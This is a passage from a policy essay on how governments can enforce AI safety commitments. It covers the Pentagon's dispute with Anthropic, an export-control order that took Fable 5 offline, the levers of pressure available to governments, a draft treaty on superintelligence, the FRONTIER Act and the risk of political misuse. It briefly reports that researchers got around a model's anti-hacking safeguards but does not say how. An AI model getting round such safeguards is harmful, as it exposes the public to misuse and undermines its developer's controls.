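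- On 27 August the California judge set aside the designation in that case. A Pentagon official replied that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.
- On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one.
- On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably do. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports.

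Anthropic has not dropped its two exceptions. Losing the contract was easy to bear directly, because it was worth about 26 hours of the company's third-quarter revenue, and sales had more than tripled since the first quarter. The ban on dealings with contractors could have hurt the company far more, but the California judge blocked the broad version within a month. The remaining ban applies only to contractors' work for the Pentagon.

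Hegseth's word "final" also gave Anthropic less reason to give way, since it suggested that doing so would not end the penalty. But Anthropic had refused before the penalty began, when it could still have avoided it, so this was mainly a case of a company openly refusing over an issue it cared a good deal about.

### The export-control order

In June the government imposed a much heavier penalty. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, its most powerful general-purpose model. Mythos 5, the same model with some of its safeguards removed, was available to selected organisations. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of the safeguards meant to stop people using Fable for hacking. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but the company resisted.

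At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the flaw was narrow and that rival models could do the same things without any bypass.

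The order was an unpublished letter that reportedly relied on export-control law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of these powers on a particular advanced model. On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos again, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic does not seem to have challenged the order in court.

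The two cases look like this side by side:

| | Pentagon designation | Export-control order |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Drop two limits on military use | Withdraw Fable; later, closer cooperation on security |
| Time to comply | Until 27 February | Reportedly about ninety minutes |
| Penalty | Loss of Pentagon work | Two models offline worldwide |
| Response | Refusal and two lawsuits | Immediate compliance, then talks |
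| Length | More than nine months so far | 19 days |
| Result | No change in Anthropic's limits | Advance testing, reports of misuse, limited access to Mythos |

Supporters of a heavy first penalty could reasonably cite the June order, which Anthropic obeyed at once. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic was preparing to go public and that investors would have worried about a government that could switch off the company's models at will.

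But the terms were also easier to accept, because they mostly extended things Anthropic was already doing. It had worked with the government on testing Fable before release, and on the day of the order it said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and clear legal process. A demand for unrestricted military use would have been much harder to settle in 19 days, even with Fable offline.

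It is also unclear how much each side gave up. The government may have wanted to end the dispute as badly as Anthropic did, since it had pulled a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a flaw that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders thought unremarkable.

### Comparing the levers

The next table compares the main ways to put pressure on a developer. The times are rough estimates and assume that whoever applies the pressure already has the legal power to do so.

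| Lever | Time to take effect | Weight | Legal basis | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Same day | Usually light | None needed | Companies polish documents and change little else |
| Public contracts | Same day for new work; months to replace a system | Light for a company with many other customers | Procurement law | The government loses a tool it uses |
| Release approval | Before the model goes on sale | Heavy | Weak in the US; interim measures in the EU | Harmless models wait too |
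| Market access | Hours to weeks | Heavy in a large market | AI Act; export controls in the US | Users lose a service |
| Chips | Months or years | Heavy, but late | Export controls | The target builds its own supply |
| Cloud services | Days | Very heavy | Would usually need a specific law or order | Unrelated services stop |

Release approval is best suited to a fast schedule because the developer loses money during any delay. A fine doesn't affect the developer until whoever sends the letters acts to impose it. If a new model needs approval, the developer earns nothing from it until the paperwork is complete, so it has a strong reason to answer letters quickly.

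The United States has already moved a long way towards such a system without passing a law. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to show their models to the government up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the process at first had no published criteria, defined timelines or legal basis, and relied on pressure. OpenAI nevertheless limited the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system.

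Leading developers went along with a process whose rules the public could not read, probably because they had just seen what happened to Fable. This counts against the view that enforcement needs clear demands. But a developer cannot prepare for a test it has not seen, and if approval depends on good relations with officials, it will work on those relations instead of on safety.

Cutting off chip sales would take much longer to have an effect, because a developer could keep training and selling models with the chips it already owns. Cutting off cloud services would be far quicker for a developer that rents its computing power, since it could lose the means to train models and to serve customers in the same week. A government might do this by threatening cloud providers with large penalties, as the law on TikTok did with hosting companies. But a cloud provider may also be one of the developer's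 main investors, as Amazon is for Anthropic, which would give it a financial reason not to cooperate.

No single government has everything it needs to impose these consequences. The American government can impose the fastest and heaviest ones, because most leading developers are American and it can switch off their models worldwide. But it used these powers in June with no published standard for what counts as an unsafe model. The European Union has a clear law and a large market, but it has few staff and no deadlines for its own actions. Most other governments would have to join one of the two, or use their own purchasing power and hope that enough others do the same.

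### Developers outside the sender's reach

Any of these measures would put little pressure on a developer that has few sales, and no staff or chips, in the jurisdiction imposing them. The developer's own government might be able to stop it but may not want to.

Z.ai, the Chinese developer that signed the Seoul commitments but never published a framework, is close to this position. In mid-June 2026, while Fable was offline, it released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model for public download. American government evaluators called it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A European ban on sales by Z.ai would not affect the copies that European companies already run on their own servers.

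*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for dealing with states that stay out. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that building it with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban very large training runs and some AI research until the work is safe. The treaty needs to reach everyone because developers outside it would catch up. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would do so in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would in perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere.

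It would start with inducements. States that joined would get security and access to computing power for permitted uses. States that stayed out would face steadily heavier measures:

1. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make chips.
2. If a state worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
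3. As a last resort, a member could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres.

In an emergency, a member could go straight to the last of these. It would have to announce what would make it stop, and then stop once the coalition confirmed that the danger had passed. These termination requirements, in the sense used earlier, are unusually clear for a threat of this severity.

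The deadlines are much shorter than in most treaties. A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and first surrender or disable its large chip clusters, so that it could not escape the ban by leaving.

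The treaty's weak point is the council that would run it, which would need consensus to order an inspection. The United States and China would be its first members, so as drafted, either could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres, as a permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to also rely on their own intelligence services, which would help detect violations but leave the two countries to argue about the penalty.

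The threat of force raises a harder problem, because a state that believes superintelligence would secure its future might respond as Japan did in 1941 and hurry to finish building it before the strike. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. They also say that the political will for their own treaty did not exist when they wrote it, and they propose building up to the treaty in stages, beginning with transparency measures.

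A government with more modest aims could act through the companies that host or use a model. Chinese models account for about 61 per cent of the text processed on OpenRouter, a large service that passes users' requests to different models. If a government barred such services from offering a model whose developer had not published a framework, most ordinary customers would stop using it, though determined users could still download the weights.

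### What current proposals would do

The main American bill is the FRONTIER Act, which six House members from both parties introduced in July 2026. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework, pay for an annual independent audit and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model, including its use inside the company, after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

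A provisional suspension would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer would get a quick hearing at which the government would have to prove its case, and the secretary would have to lift the order once the risk had passed. The sections on terms and review dates recommend something similar. The periods also suit the pace of the technology, since models would go through less than half a doubling in 45 days.

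The bill sets a fine of up to $10 million a day for defying an order. That maximum is fixed. It is about 5 per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the share will shrink if revenue keeps growing. Wilful violations would also be crimes, which managers are likely to take more seriously than the fine.

The secretary could use the emergency suspension power only after finding a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, so it could not be used against a developer for being three months late with a framework. The bill also gives the new office that would run the system no power to demand documents, so the office would struggle to pursue a developer that sent in a two-line report and then went silent. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have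 to introduce it again.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so enforcement would probably depend at first on the powers each country already has.

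The compact could easily end up like the Seoul commitments, a good list of promises with no consequence for missing them. Its negotiators could reduce that risk without much difficulty by giving each promise a date, naming a body to certify whether signatories have met it, and publishing the results. Governments that find penalties too controversial in 2027 could add them later, when the published results would show which signatories had missed their deadlines.

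### Would penalties slow only the cautious?

Critics of enforcement say that it mostly affects companies that were already trying to be safe. A cautious developer is easy to penalise because it signs the commitments, reports its incidents and keeps an office in the regulator's capital, while a reckless one avoids all three. The EU's first formal cases look likely to be against two companies that reported their own incidents, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic for limits that a less careful company might never have set. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which warns that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a ban.

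This is a strong objection to penalties that depend on what a company has signed or disclosed. It is much weaker against rules that apply to every model above a certain capability level, since a developer can't escape those by refusing to sign. On testing, the Atlantic Council similarly argues that companies will volunteer less if what they volunteer can trigger enforcement, and that the threshold for a review should therefore rest on something else.

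Penalties could still slow developers in one country while their foreign rivals catch up. The danger depends on how long the delay lasts. Fable was offline for 19 days, about a tenth of a six-month lead, and Anthropic could continue its research in the meantime. A sender could impose a suspension of that length once or twice without changing who leads. A six-month suspension could erase such a lead, so before imposing one, a sender would need to know what it could do about the developer in second place.

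### Weights that nobody can recall

The threat of a long ban may push a developer to publish its model's weights (see the section on heavy penalties), and no later penalty can recall them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

If a model could do serious harm, the only reliable approach is to act before its release, so the first deadline has to fall while the developer is still training or testing it. Whoever imposes the consequences also needs the power to order a temporary hold. The Commission has that power under its new rules, and the FRONTIER Act would give it to the commerce secretary.

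A penalty imposed after a model's release can still influence the developer's next model. Z.ai will want chips, customers and hosting for the successor to GLM-5.2, and whoever imposes the penalty could make these conditional on a published safety framework.

### Political misuse

A government that can switch off a model for safety reasons can also do it to punish the developer. This has arguably happened already. The California judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Washington court did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part, because the law in its case concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the court counted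 training Claude to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" it. On that reading, a developer can be penalised for a safety measure.

At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could cut off access to American AI overnight, it would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. A customer in Paris or Delhi who fears losing access can download a Chinese model instead, and Western regulators have little influence over its developer.

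Several safeguards would help. De Mooy recommends publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests themselves secret, as export rules for encryption have long done. The Atlantic Council would require a written finding of broad, continuing harm before the government could order the suspension of a public model. The government would have to notify Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government had new evidence. The Council would also have a standards body judge the model and let the Commerce Department act only on that body's finding.

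The split is probably the most valuable of these. The law behind the Pentagon's surviving designation already required a written determination, including a finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Hegseth supplied that determination four days after announcing the result. An official who has decided to punish a company can usually write down a reason, but may find it much harder to get one from an independent body.

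Courts are a slower protection. The California judge temporarily blocked one designation in only 17 days, but Anthropic lost its challenge to the other, and that ruling came almost seven months after the determination, by which time models had gone through nearly two doublings. A less wealthy developer might have given in long before then, whether or not the penalty was lawful.

Staged deadlines would give a government somewhat less room to single out a company that has annoyed it, provided the government must publish its demands, dates and penalties in advance and apply them to every developer above the same threshold. A president determined to target one company could still turn to another law, as the Pentagon did when it used two at once. The Atlantic Council accepts that a statute cannot stop a future administration from acting differently, and argues only that it would give companies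 and courts a clear standard to hold that administration to.
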